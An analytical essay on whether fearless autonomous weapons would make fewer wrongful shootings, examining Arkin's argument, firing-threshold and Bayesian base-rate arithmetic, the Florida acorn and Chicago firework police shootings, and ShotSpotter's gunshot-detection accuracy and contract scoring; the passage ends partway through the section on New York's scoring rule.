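# Would armed machines avoid panic errors such as mistaking a firework for a gunshot?

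## The claim about fearless machines and the arithmetic of a decision to shoot

An armed person who hears a loud bang nearby may have only a second or two to decide whether somebody is shooting. Most bangs are harmless, such as a firework, a backfiring car or a dropped pallet, but a few are gunshots. A person who mistakes a harmless noise for an attack may kill someone who posed no danger, while failing to recognize a real attack may get them or others killed. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, must also distinguish threats from harmless things.

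Since the 2000s some roboticists, officials and company founders have argued that machines would make this decision better than people do, in large part because machines feel no fear. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fear for one's own life causes many wrongful shootings.
2. A machine needs no drive to preserve itself.
3. It can therefore hold fire when in doubt.
4. Its recognition of threats would be at least as good as a person's.

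The conclusion that armed machines would shoot fewer harmless people by mistake depends on all four premises. If fear causes few wrongful shootings, removing it would prevent few of them. If the machine is bad at telling a firework from a gunshot, it may still shoot the person standing next to the firework, even though it feels no fear.

### Who has made the argument

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, gives the fullest early version of the claim. The article draws mainly on his 2009 book. Arkin expects future robots to do better than soldiers for several reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself when it cannot identify what it has detected, and a commander can sacrifice it, so there is "no need" to shoot first and ask questions later. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. Robots need not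 suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the habit of people under stress of bending new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin also thinks robots will have better sensors and will combine information from more sources faster than a person could.

He openly acknowledges doubt about the fourth premise. The "daunting problems remaining" that he lists include developing perception software good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants, and he writes that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

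The first premise needs more scrutiny than it gets. Arkin quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer, who wrote that "fear and hysteria are always latent in combat", but Arkin's main data concern anger and mistreatment, and are little evidence that fear makes soldiers shoot. They come from a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it as those with low levels. Arkin also takes two lists from other writers, of 11 explanations for war crimes and 12 reasons why people kill civilians in war. Neither list includes fear for one's own life; the nearest entries are probably the stress of serving in a short-handed unit and plain human error. He also cites interviews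 with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure, but if it is roughly right, danger does not make every soldier shoot.

The first premise may still be true, but it needs support. The more direct support comes from policing, where officers have opened fire after hearing harmless noises.

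Matt Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, applied the argument to the police, days after officers in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. He argued that officers who face danger, or only believe they do, can panic and use lethal force out of self-preservation, and that an officer steering a device from a control room would feel no such compulsion. Remote control already removes the shooter's fear of being shot, but a person still has to recognise whether there is a threat. The first two premises therefore support moving the human out of danger, while removing the human from the decision requires the fourth premise or some other reason, such as the risk that radio jamming will cut the operator off. Scherer also warned that police may use force more often when it carries no risk to them. If a machine halved the number of wrongful shootings per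 encounter but police sent it into three times as many encounters, wrongful shootings would go up by half.

The US government has made a version of the same case in arms-control talks. Its statement *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), to the group of governmental experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention, lists ways new weapons technology could reduce risks to civilians. One is "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense", which matches the second and third premises. Another is automating the selection and engagement of targets to improve speed, precision and accuracy. These two aims can conflict, because a machine that doesn't need to fire immediately helps bystanders only if its owner lets it wait, and an owner who bought it for speed may not.

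By 2026 a robot manufacturer was making this argument. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a report for TIME magazine, describes the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot from the San Francisco company Foundation. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran of more than 300 combat missions, told the magazine that there was a "moral imperative" to send such robots to war instead of soldiers. The reprint in The Independent (Uganda), *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), paraphrases his case that robots do not suffer from fatigue or fear, and that humanoid soldiers would act with more restraint and precision and avoid war crimes caused by stress. The claim about restraint is the third premise, and the claim about precision is close to the fourth.

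Foundation's robots cannot yet provide evidence for either. According to *could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a June 2026 BBC report reprinted by Hiru News, the MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw had no battery and could not get up after a fall. The company's work with the US military covers handling weapons but not firing them, though its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said that testing in Ukraine includes weaponisation. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, from later in 2026, reports that around ten humanoids have been deployed so far, in all kinds of work. Neither the TIME report nor the BBC's describes a trial in which a Phantom had to tell a threat from a harmless person.

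Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise, or the whole idea of leaving the decision to a machine. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *The Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would not be consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Robert Griffin, who builds humanoid robots at a non-profit institute in Florida, told the BBC that such systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". He said soldiers had fooled military AI by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

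Real cases test all four premises. The police shootings bear on the first. Arkin later designed a program for withholding fire, which bears on the second and third. The records of gunshot detectors, a school camera system, air-defence batteries and a self-targeting drone bear on the fourth, because all of them have been used to recognise threats outside the laboratory.

### The firing threshold

Simple arithmetic helps show what fear changes in a decision to shoot and what it doesn't. A person or machine making that decision can treat something harmless as a threat, which is a false alarm, or treat a real threat as harmless, which is a miss. Nobody can entirely avoid both errors when the evidence is ambiguous, so the question is how sure one should be before firing.

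Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let L_wrong be the loss from shooting a harmless person and L_miss the loss from holding fire against a real attacker, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Someone who fires is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from firing is (1 − p) × L_wrong. Someone who holds fire is wrong with probability p, so the expected loss from holding is p × L_miss. Firing is the less costly choice when

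p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_wrong,

and rearranging for p gives the point at which the two are equal:

p* = L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).

This p* is the firing threshold, the probability of a real threat above which a person or machine fires. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful shot counts as 20 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. With that 20-to-1 weighting, if the evidence makes a threat 90% likely, firing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Holding fire is therefore the right choice, even though the threat is probably real.

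A terrified officer may, for a moment, count his own death as 20 times as bad as a stranger's. He will then fire if he thinks the probability of a threat is above 1/21, or 4.8%, even at something he would, on reflection, call very probably harmless. Lowering the firing threshold, as fear does here, without changing the ability to tell threats from harmless things is a bias shift.

The second premise concerns L_miss. When only the robot is at risk, a miss means losing only hardware. Pathak hopes to bring the price of a Phantom below $20,000. If we set the loss from a wrongful killing at $2 million, a deliberately low figure, the ratio is 100 to 1 and the threshold for firing rises to 99.0%. I think this advantage is the strongest part of the case for machines. Arkin is right that a robot guarding only itself has almost no excuse for firing on a doubtful target.

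But armed robots will seldom guard only themselves. When a robot is protecting a squad of soldiers or a school, a miss may lead to someone's death. If a miss and a mistaken shot would each lead to one death, the losses are equal and the threshold drops back to 50%. If a miss would lead to 100 deaths and a mistaken shot to one, the threshold is about 1%. Pathak told the BBC that a human should approve any use of lethal force, with exceptions where autonomous fire might be needed to avoid a catastrophic outcome. In those exceptions L_miss is enormous, so the formula gives the lowest thresholds for firing. A machine that feels no fear can therefore end up with the same threshold as a frightened officer.

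The formula also treats the decision as final, so it overstates the case for shooting. A soldier or machine that holds fire can usually still shoot a moment later, with more information, but a shot can't be undone. The value of waiting depends on how dangerous it is, and here again a machine that can absorb a hit has an advantage over a person who can't.

### How much to believe an alarm

The decision depends on p as well as the threshold, and people tend to misjudge p in a predictable way.

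Suppose a guard post has a detector that listens for gunfire. It catches 95% of gunshots and wrongly flags 2% of other bangs. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the bang was a gunshot depends partly on the base rate, which is how often a given kind of signal comes from a real threat, before the particular signal is examined. The detector's specifications don't include the base rate, and many people would overlook it and put the probability at about 95%. Suppose 1 bang in 500 near this post is a gunshot.

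It helps to count. Of 50,000 bangs, 100 are gunshots and 49,900 are not. The detector flags 95 of the gunshots. It also flags 2% of the harmless bangs, which is 998. That makes 1,093 alarms, of which 95 are right, so the chance that any one alarm signals a real gunshot is 95/1,093, or 8.7%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

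(0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998) = 0.087.

The detector still provides useful evidence, since its alarm raises the probability of a real threat more than fortyfold, from 0.2% to 8.7%. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an alarm if the threat is real divided by the probability of an alarm if it is not. Here that is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 1 to 499, by 47.5 gives 47.5 to 499, which is again a probability of 8.7%.

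In this form, the rule gives the evidence needed to justify a shot. At equal losses the odds have to reach 1 to 1, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 499. At the 20-to-1 weighting it must be above 9,980. A single alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 47.5, so the designer of an armed guard would want to combine several sensors. That one alarm still raises the probability to 8.7%, which is enough for the terrified officer to fire, because his threshold is 4.8%. On those numbers he is wrong about 91 times in 100.

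The same alarm is much more likely to be right in a building where a gunman is already shooting. Perhaps half of all bangs there are gunshots, and then an alarm is right 97.9% of the time. A person or machine therefore needs the right base rate to judge how far to trust an alarm. An officer who has heard all week about attacks on police may behave as though 1 bang in 10 were a gunshot, and the same alarm then seems 84% certain to him. An observer would see no difference between him and an officer with a lowered threshold, since both fire on weak evidence. Fear cannot inflate a machine's estimate, but its base rate still comes from training data or an engineer's setting, and a figure suited to a battlefield will be badly wrong outside a supermarket.

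### Poor discrimination and a low threshold

A wrongful shot can result from either of two faults. The shooter may have been poor at discrimination (telling gunshots from other bangs), or may have discriminated as well as anyone could but fired on too little evidence. The detector shows how the remedies for these faults differ.

In this example, the detector scores every bang by how much it resembles a gunshot and sounds the alarm when the score is above a cut-off. The scores for gunshots and for harmless bangs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. For a fixed base rate, each firing threshold corresponds to one cut-off, so lowering the threshold means lowering the cut-off. The table shows the results for the same 50,000 bangs when the cut-off is moved and when the detector is improved instead.

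| Detector | Gunshots caught, of 100 | Harmless bangs flagged, of 49,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 998 | 8.7% |
| Same detector, lower cut-off | nearly 100 | 9,980 | 1.0% |
| Same detector, higher cut-off | 73 | 50 | 59% |
| Better detector | 95 | 50 | 66% |

The second row shows a bias shift, which catches almost five more gunshots but adds about 9,000 false alarms. The third row shows restraint. False alarms fall from 998 to 50, but missed gunshots rise from 5 to 27. Only the last row cuts false alarms without adding misses, and that requires a better detector rather than a change of temperament.

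Removing fear directly affects the threshold, because being aimed at will not move a machine from the first row to the second. But people choose the threshold, and therefore the row the machine starts in. They can set it low out of caution about their own troops or impatience with a machine that keeps failing to fire. The third premise is that a machine *can* hold fire when in doubt, but whether it does depends on the threshold they choose.

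Removing fear would improve discrimination only partly. Fear probably impairs perception as well as lowering the threshold for firing, so a machine that avoided what Arkin calls scenario fulfilment, the failure to take in contrary evidence, would avoid some human mistakes. It would still make others. The Independent (Uganda) reprints an example from the TIME report in which a child holding open scissors runs towards a soldier. A person sees at once that the danger is slight, but a machine that has learned to associate a fast approach and a blade with an attack might put the probability of a threat at 99%. A firing threshold of 95.2% protects the child only if the machine is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is poorly calibrated, an estimate like this can exceed the threshold and the machine will shoot, even though the threshold is exactly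 where a careful designer wanted it.

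## The acorn and the firework: how frightened officers misfire

On 12 November 2023 a sheriff's deputy in Okaloosa County, Florida, fired at a handcuffed man in the back of a patrol car after an acorn landed on its roof. About ten weeks later a police officer in Chicago fired towards a boy who had just let off a firework. Neither the man nor the boy was hurt. These shootings are good evidence that frightened officers sometimes shoot at harmless noises, as the first premise claims. But they can't show how often this happens, and fear explains less of each shooting than it first seems.

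### An acorn on a car roof

The deputies had come to an apartment complex near Fort Walton Beach because a woman, Celestiana Lopez, said that her boyfriend, Marquis Jackson, would not return her car and was sending her threats. The fullest account of what followed is Captain Robert Wagner's *Final Investigative Report* (2024), the record of the sheriff's internal investigation. One of Jackson's messages was a photograph of what looked like a firearm suppressor, or silencer, held against the dashboard of Lopez's car. The photograph showed less than two inches of a grey cylinder and no part of a gun.

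Jackson walked up while the deputies were still dealing with Lopez's complaint. Deputy Jesse Hernandez patted him down and, with another deputy, handcuffed him. The other deputy searched Jackson more thoroughly while Hernandez stood by. Neither deputy found a gun, and they put Jackson in the back of Hernandez's car, behind a cage.

After the deputies had led Jackson away, Sergeant Beth Roberts asked Lopez whether Jackson's gun had any attachments. Lopez asked, "Like a silencer?" Roberts said yes, and Lopez nodded. Hernandez was present when they discussed a photograph, but he saw it only from a distance and took Roberts's word for what it showed. Lopez had also told him that Jackson usually kept a gun on him or in his car, and Hernandez went back to search Jackson a third time.

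Wagner timed the next 17 seconds from the deputies' body cameras, partly by counting frames.

| Seconds after the acorn landed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hernandez begins to fall |
| 1.1 | He shouts "Shots fired!" for the first of four times |
| 5.9 | His pistol comes into view |
| 7.6 | Roberts, who has run over, asks "Where? Right there?" |
| 8.7 | Hernandez answers "In the car" and fires |
| 9.0 | Roberts fires |
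| 12.3 | Roberts stops firing |
| 15.0 | Hernandez, lying on his side and still shooting, shouts that he is hit |
| 16.9 | He fires the last round in his pistol |

Jackson's lawyers, BNCL Law (2024), put the total at at least 32 rounds when they announced legal action against the county. The police later released Jackson without charge, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Florida deputy mistakes falling acorn for gunshot, fires into patrol car*.

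Hernandez told investigators that he had heard a suppressed gunshot and, almost at the same moment, felt an impact on the upper right side of his body. Then his legs gave way. Nothing had hit him, and investigators found no mark on his uniform or ballistic vest. He had spent ten years as an army officer and had heard suppressed weapons before, so inexperience with guns doesn't explain the mistake. When investigators showed him still images of the acorn from his body camera, he said it could have made the sound, but he didn't think so. He also wrongly remembered that he had stopped shooting because he had reached cover. In the video, he empties his pistol several seconds before he starts crawling towards it.

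### Why the investigation faulted one shooter and cleared the other

Wagner judged both shooters by the standard of objective reasonableness, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* in 1989. A reviewer must judge the force from "the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", using what the officer knew at the time. The reviewer weighs factors such as the seriousness of the crime, the suspect's threat or resistance, and the danger to officers and the public, and makes allowance for split-second decisions. The officer's motives do not count. Sincere terror is therefore no defence by itself, because a reasonable officer with the same information must also have been able to see a threat.

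Hernandez failed that test. The only outside event that Wagner could verify was the sound, and he concluded that it "alone would not justify shooting into the vehicle". The car had no broken glass or other damage to suggest a shot from inside. Sheriff Eric Aden said he believed Hernandez had felt his life was in immediate peril, KSL reported, but this did not change the finding. Hernandez had already resigned. The state attorney's office found no probable cause for criminal charges, according to WMNF's *A Florida Panhandle sheriff's deputy fired shots toward a handcuffed suspect*, and Aden said his department would use the case in training.

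Wagner cleared Roberts, who had never seen Jackson do anything threatening with a weapon either. He listed more than thirty things that she knew or believed when she fired. The most important came in the last few seconds. A deputy she had worked with and trusted was shouting in terror that somebody had fired. He had fallen in the open and seemed unable to get up. She asked him what was happening and where, and he answered both questions.

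By the legal test this seems right to me, but the result is odd. Roberts's decision to shoot counts as reasonable and Hernandez's does not, even though she was relying on his mistake about the acorn and her shots were no safer for Jackson than his. The sheriff's policy requires each deputy who shoots to have "independent reasoning", which it does not define. Roberts had heard a noise too, but she couldn't identify it and first took it for Jackson kicking the cage or a window. Apart from that noise, all her evidence that anybody had fired a shot came from Hernandez. The other items on the list concern whether Jackson was dangerous or where he was.

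### A firework in Chicago

The Chicago officers had also been warned. On 25 January 2024, three of them were in a marked car, responding to an alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that reports suspected gunfire, according to the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA, 2024), which investigates shootings by the city's police. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024) gives the time as about 11:30 at night. The officers saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, a firework went off with a loud bang, and that officer fired in the boy's direction. COPA confirmed that nobody had used a gun against the officers, and the police recovered no weapon.

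Just before the bang, one officer had asked the boy, "What you doing bro, you good?", according to Rachel Hochhauser, a legal intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes ShotSpotter. That doesn't sound like a question to a suspected gunman, so the bang probably changed the officers' view of him. HuffPost described doorbell-camera footage in which the boy, who has been playing basketball, drops what look like firecrackers and runs off with the ball. He then runs back, shouting to the officers that it's "just fireworks".

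The first police account did not include his explanation. According to Hochhauser, the police initially said they had fired at a "man" who had shot at officers, and HuffPost reported that they described an adult who then fled. COPA publicly corrected this on 27 February, when it released the videos.

The outcome of the investigation is unclear. COPA promises to post a final report on every investigation that results in findings, but none on this shooting seems to be public. HuffPost reported that the officer who fired went on administrative duty for 30 days, while Hochhauser wrote that all the officers present did.

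There also seems to be no official finding about what set off the original alert. The closest thing is the Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024), which attributed it to what "likely were just fireworks". If that is correct, no gunman was involved at any stage, and a machine's false alarm sent three officers to the place where one of them made a similar mistake.

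### Shooting at suspects who shoot back

It is hard to tell from either case how much fear contributed, because nobody knows what a calm officer would have done. An experiment can vary the danger while keeping the decision the same. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or revealed they had no gun and surrendered. The officers had to shoot only the armed suspects. To make the officers anxious, the experimenters used a "shoot-back cannon" that fired small plastic bullets at them. In the calmer condition, they switched the cannon off.

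According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the paper by the newsletter tacticalscience, the officers had about 15 years' service on average. They stood five metres from a life-size projection, with a pistol that fired blanks and a laser, and went through 48 trials in each condition. The cannon was aimed at their legs and hit each of them five to seven times. With the cannon on, officers reported more anxiety and their hearts beat faster, as intended.

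Officers shot about 12% of surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18% with it on. With it on, they also fired sooner at armed suspects, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493. Their aim got somewhat worse, but they still generally shot the suspects they were supposed to shoot. The extra errors were mostly decisions to shoot suspects who were surrendering. If anxiety had only made officers worse at telling a gun from an empty hand, they would probably also have spared more armed suspects. The experimenters concluded that anxiety had produced a response bias towards shooting, which matches the bias shift described in section one.

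The experimenters also fitted 20 of the 36 officers with eye trackers to test whether anxious officers were looking in the wrong place. Anxiety did not significantly change how they scanned the scene, how soon they looked at the suspect or how long they looked at suspects who were surrendering. The experimenters concluded that anxious officers took in much the same view but acted more on what they expected to see. The timing supports this, since officers fired mistaken shots about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, probably too soon to have checked the suspect's hands.

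I put less weight on the gaze result than on the error rates. Twenty people is a small sample for concluding that nothing changed, and the suspects appeared so abruptly that the participants had little time to look anywhere else. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found that officers under threat do shift their gaze towards an opponent's head and weapon.

A real gunfight could have a larger effect, because plastic bullets frighten people much less than real ones and these officers were calmer by temperament than the general population. But when armed suspects keep appearing in a test, all the officers learn to expect a gun. The 12% and 18% therefore can't be used to estimate how often police shoot people who surrender on the street.

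The 12% matters at least as much as the 18% for the claim about machines. Officers shot about 18 of every 100 surrendering suspects when the suspects could hurt them and about 12 when they couldn't, so switching off the cannon removed only a third of the mistaken shots. Fear could account for more than a third, since the officers may still have been a little tense with the cannon off. But officers fired prematurely in both conditions, which suggests that people who expect a gun will sometimes fire before they have looked, even when nothing threatens them.

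### What would be left without fear

In both shootings, somebody had told the officers to expect a gun. The mention of a silencer in Florida was especially important. A soft pop is ordinarily good evidence that nobody has fired a pistol a few feet away, but once Hernandez believed that Jackson owned a silencer, he would have expected a gunshot to sound like that. Roberts had other reasons to expect the worst. She was supervising a shift that had been through a shooting six days earlier, in which a man struggling with a deputy got hold of a gun and fired it. She had also seen training videos of officers who had missed a weapon in a search.

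There is nothing wrong with using such information. The trouble in Florida was that other information pointed the other way and seems to have counted for little. Suppose the chance that Jackson was carrying a gun was 50% when he arrived, that a quick pat-down misses one gun in five, and that a thorough search misses one in ten. If the two searches fail independently, both would miss a gun one time in 50, and the chance that he still had one in the car was

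0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5) = 0.0196,

or about 2%. He would also have had to fire it with his hands cuffed. A machine could do this sum without effort, but only if its designers had given it a way to take account of the searches. A robot that received the message "suspect has a gun with a silencer" and nothing about the searches would go on treating a soft pop as a likely shot, without any fear at all.

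Officers can also misuse a warning by counting it twice, as Chicago illustrates. Suppose an officer's ear is as good as the imaginary gunshot detector from section one, whose alarm multiplies the odds of gunfire by 47.5. An alert followed by a bang would then multiply the odds by 47.5 twice, raising the probability from 0.2% to 82%. That is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the same boy's fireworks caused both, the bang adds very little and the probability should stay near 8.7%. An anxious officer is unlikely to make this correction in the time it takes to get out of a car. A program won't make it either unless somebody has written it to check whether two alarms could have a common cause.

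Fear has its clearest effect on the firing threshold, so removing it should help there. The Chicago shot looks like this kind of error, since the officer fired on little more than a bang. The Florida shooting fits less well, because Hernandez was convinced that Jackson had shot him. He had more than eight seconds between the acorn and his first shot to notice that nothing else had come from the car. He stayed convinced because he thought he had felt an impact and because his legs felt weak, a weakness he later put down partly to adrenaline. Fear seems to have produced false evidence that he had been hit. A robot has no adrenaline, and a working impact sensor would have recorded no hit. I think this is the best support in the two cases for people who want fearless machines.

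It does not apply to Roberts. When Wagner asked whether she had thought her own life was in danger, she said she didn't know if she had immediately thought that. She said she fired "because I needed to protect Jesse". She was certainly frightened, but for Hernandez. The second premise, that a machine needs no drive to preserve itself, would make no difference if a robot in her place had the job of protecting him. The robot would have the same reason to fire, and its threshold for firing would depend on how its designers had weighed Hernandez's life against Jackson's.

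Fear also only partly explains why the shooting spread from Hernandez to Roberts. His terrified voice and face helped to persuade her, and a calm partner would have shown her neither. But she also believed him because, in her experience, you did not question his word. She called her repeated questions a "triple affirmation", although all the answers came from Hernandez, who was mistaken. She later said she had been 98% sure that Jackson was in the back of the car. She was right, but his being there had no bearing on whether he had fired. Shooting doesn't always spread this way, either. Three officers were present in Chicago, and COPA's account mentions only one who fired.

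Engineers could easily build the same fault into a group of armed robots. Suppose one robot classifies a noise as a gunshot and sends the others the message "shots fired, vehicle". If each of them treats the message as fresh evidence, they may all cross their firing thresholds within milliseconds, leaving no time for anybody to ask where the shots came from. If they then report their own alarms back, the first robot's alarm will seem confirmed. Even if a second robot analyzed the recording separately, that might not help, because a robot running the same software will probably make the same mistake.

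To limit this, the robots could share recordings and sensor readings instead of conclusions, and count each source only once. A stricter rule would forbid a robot to fire until its own sensors had picked up a sign of attack. That rule would have held back a machine in Roberts's position, since she saw nothing come from the car. It would also hold back a machine whose partner really was under fire from a gunman the machine could not see.

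## Gunshot detectors that must tell gunfire from fireworks

Gunshot detectors already do part of what an armed robot would have to do. They register a bang, locate its source and classify it as gunfire or something else. Neither the software nor the people who check its output are in danger, so fear cannot explain their mistakes. The detectors' record is therefore a good test of the fourth premise, that a machine would recognise threats at least as well as a person.

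The best-known detector is ShotSpotter, whose alert sent three officers to the street in Chicago where a boy was letting off fireworks. Police in more than 180 American cities use it, according to company figures cited in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026).

### From a bang to an alert

A gun makes a muzzle blast as gas leaves the barrel, and a bullet traveling faster than sound also makes a small sonic boom. In *Gunshot Detection*, a guide for police departments, Mares (2022) explains that most commercial systems use the muzzle blast because it shows more accurately where the gun was.

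ShotSpotter's microphones are spread across a neighbourhood. When one picks up a short, sudden sound, it records the audio and the exact time of arrival. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so microphones at different distances register the same bang at slightly different times. If a bang reaches microphone A half a second before microphone B, the source is about 172 metres closer to A, which places it somewhere on a particular curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the bang usually came from the point where the two cross. This method is called multilateration. An error of 73 milliseconds in one arrival time changes the calculated difference in distance by 25 metres, which is the largest location error that New York's police contract allows.

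SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, describes the rest of the process. After three or more sensors detect a sound and the system locates it, software turns the recordings into a composite image. A machine-learning program, trained on 25 years of gunshots and other noises, uses the image to dismiss sounds that are clearly not gunfire. A person at a review centre then replays the remaining sounds from several sensors, looks at the waveforms and either dismisses the incident or alerts the police.

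The company aims to do all this in under a minute. It took 43 seconds on average in New York in June 2023, according to the City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. That is fast enough for sending a patrol car, but a robot guarding people under fire could not wait that long. It would need either a much faster human reviewer or software good enough to work without one.

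### What separates a gunshot from a firework

Reviewers at SoundThinking listen for rhythm and loudness. Shots from one gun tend to come at a steady pace and with similar loudness. Firecrackers go off irregularly, in overlapping pulses of uneven strength, and larger fireworks often make a small bang followed by a big one. William Zeller, a firearms instructor in Indiana, said in WBEZ's *Gunshot Or Firework?*, a 2017 Chicago public radio report, that fireworks also usually have a lighter, almost tinny tone and lack the sound of a bullet travelling through the air. Zeller said he could tell a 9mm round from a .45 by sound, but he couldn't always tell a pistol from a firework.

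Several of these cues, such as rhythm and comparison between shots, need more than one bang. The sound of the bullet doesn't help if the bullet was slower than sound or the microphone was in the wrong place to pick it up.

Echoes make gunfire harder to tell from fireworks. On a street of tall buildings, the sound of one shot can reach a microphone several times, first directly and then off the walls. The microphone then records overlapping pulses of uneven strength, which is close to how SoundThinking describes firecrackers. If a building blocks the direct path, the microphone records only the echo, which arrives late and makes the calculated location less accurate.

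Distance makes loudness a less reliable way to tell gunfire from fireworks. In open air a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a gun 400 metres away is as loud at the microphone as a firework 25 metres away that is 24 decibels quieter at its source. A network of microphones has an advantage over an officer's ears because it calculates the distance to the bang and can correct for it. The correction is rough because nobody knows how much sound the buildings in between have absorbed.

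Background noise mostly causes detectors to miss gunshots. Mares says high wind, thunder and rain can drown out gunfire. When ShotSpotter missed shots in Manhattan, the company blamed street noise, the density of the buildings and, in Harlem, their construction.

### Two days in July

The hardest days of the year for an American gunshot detector are around Independence Day. SoundThinking has published its figures for 4 and 5 July 2025:

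| Stage | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Three or more sensors detected a sound and the system located it | 972,242 |
| Software dismissed it | nearly 862,000 |
| Software passed it to a human reviewer | just over 110,000 |
| Reviewer sent an alert to the police | 2,117 |

The company says its software "accurately dismissed more than 89%" of the incidents. The counts imply about 88.7%. More importantly, they don't show how many of the dismissed sounds were gunfire, so they can't establish that the dismissals were accurate. If 1 in 1,000 of the dismissed sounds was a shooting, the software would have discarded about 860 shootings in two days.

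The counts also don't show how many of the 2,117 alerts were right. SoundThinking writes that it holds its reviewers to "99 percent accuracy", but doesn't define the phrase. If it means that reviewers correctly classify 99% of gunshots and 99% of harmless bangs, then among about 110,000 sounds, nearly all of them harmless, they would mistake about 1,090 harmless bangs for gunfire. Only about 1,025 of the 2,117 alerts would then be real, and more than half would be false. For 95% of the alerts to be right, reviewers could mistake only about 1 harmless bang in 1,000 for gunfire. Perhaps they are that good, since they have replays and several recordings of each sound, but the published figures don't establish it.

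On its own, the software passed about 52 sounds to reviewers for every one that they judged to be gunfire. If the reviewers were right, a robot that fired whenever this software failed to dismiss a bang would have been wrong about 98 times in 100. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the software's designers expect people to check its output and can let doubtful sounds through. A stand-alone version would need a higher cut-off and would miss more gunfire. Independence Day is also an extreme case, because gunfire makes up a far smaller share of bangs than on an ordinary night. But an armed robot would have to cope with that day too, and unless somebody adjusted the share it expected, it would judge bangs as if it were an ordinary night.

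### New York's 940 alerts

Officers who go to the scene can sometimes find out whether an alert was right. The New York auditors checked police records for what officers found after each of the 940 alerts in June 2023. Officers confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%). They classified 47 alerts (5%) as unfounded, the category for things like firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed, meaning officers found too little evidence to say either way.

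The police department objected to the auditors' use of these figures. It argued that its records show only what officers concluded at the scene, and that a later investigation may turn up proof of a shooting. The auditors answered that nobody could test this because the department doesn't track when later investigations change those conclusions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted a related statement in its report on the audit, which said that people who fire guns leave quickly and often pick up their shell casings.

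The police are right that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. On these records, the share of correct alerts could be as low as 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, or as high as 95%, if every one was real. The true share could be lower still, because the department counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and the caller may have been fooled by the same firework that triggered the alert. There were separate 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, though officers may have found other evidence for many of them.

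People on both sides have claimed more than this evidence allows. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), a press release about a dispute over procurement rules, the comptroller said that false positives sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time. His own auditors had found only 5% of alerts to be unfounded. On the other side, Dennis Mares, the criminologist who wrote the police guide, reasonably objected to calling alerts without immediate evidence "false positives" in *ShotSpotter Criticism Distracts from a Real Debate About Police Technology*, on ShotSpotter's website. But he also wrote that such an alert "most likely was" gunfire, which the New York records don't support either.

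SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm the company hired to check, confirmed an accuracy rate of 97.69% in its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*. But the company's calculation relies on clients to report possible errors. An officer who searches an empty street and finds nothing has no error to report, so an alert like most of those in New York would probably count as correct. The 47 unfounded alerts alone come to ten times the claimed false-positive rate, although the two figures cover different periods and may have different denominators.

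### A scoring rule that rewards false alarms

New York's contract with the company includes a performance target of 90%. Each borough's score for the month is

published / (published + missed + false negatives).

Published incidents are the alerts the company sends. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings the sensors did not detect, and false negatives are shootings the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. Both are misses in this report's terms. If a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough.

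The formula counts correct and false alerts the same way. In January 2022, for example, the company published 102 alerts in Manhattan, and there were 18 missed incidents and 2 false negatives, giving a score of 102/122, or 84%. No penalty was at stake that month because the target took effect only in March.

| Manhattan, January 2022 | Alerts | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 102 | 20 | 84% |
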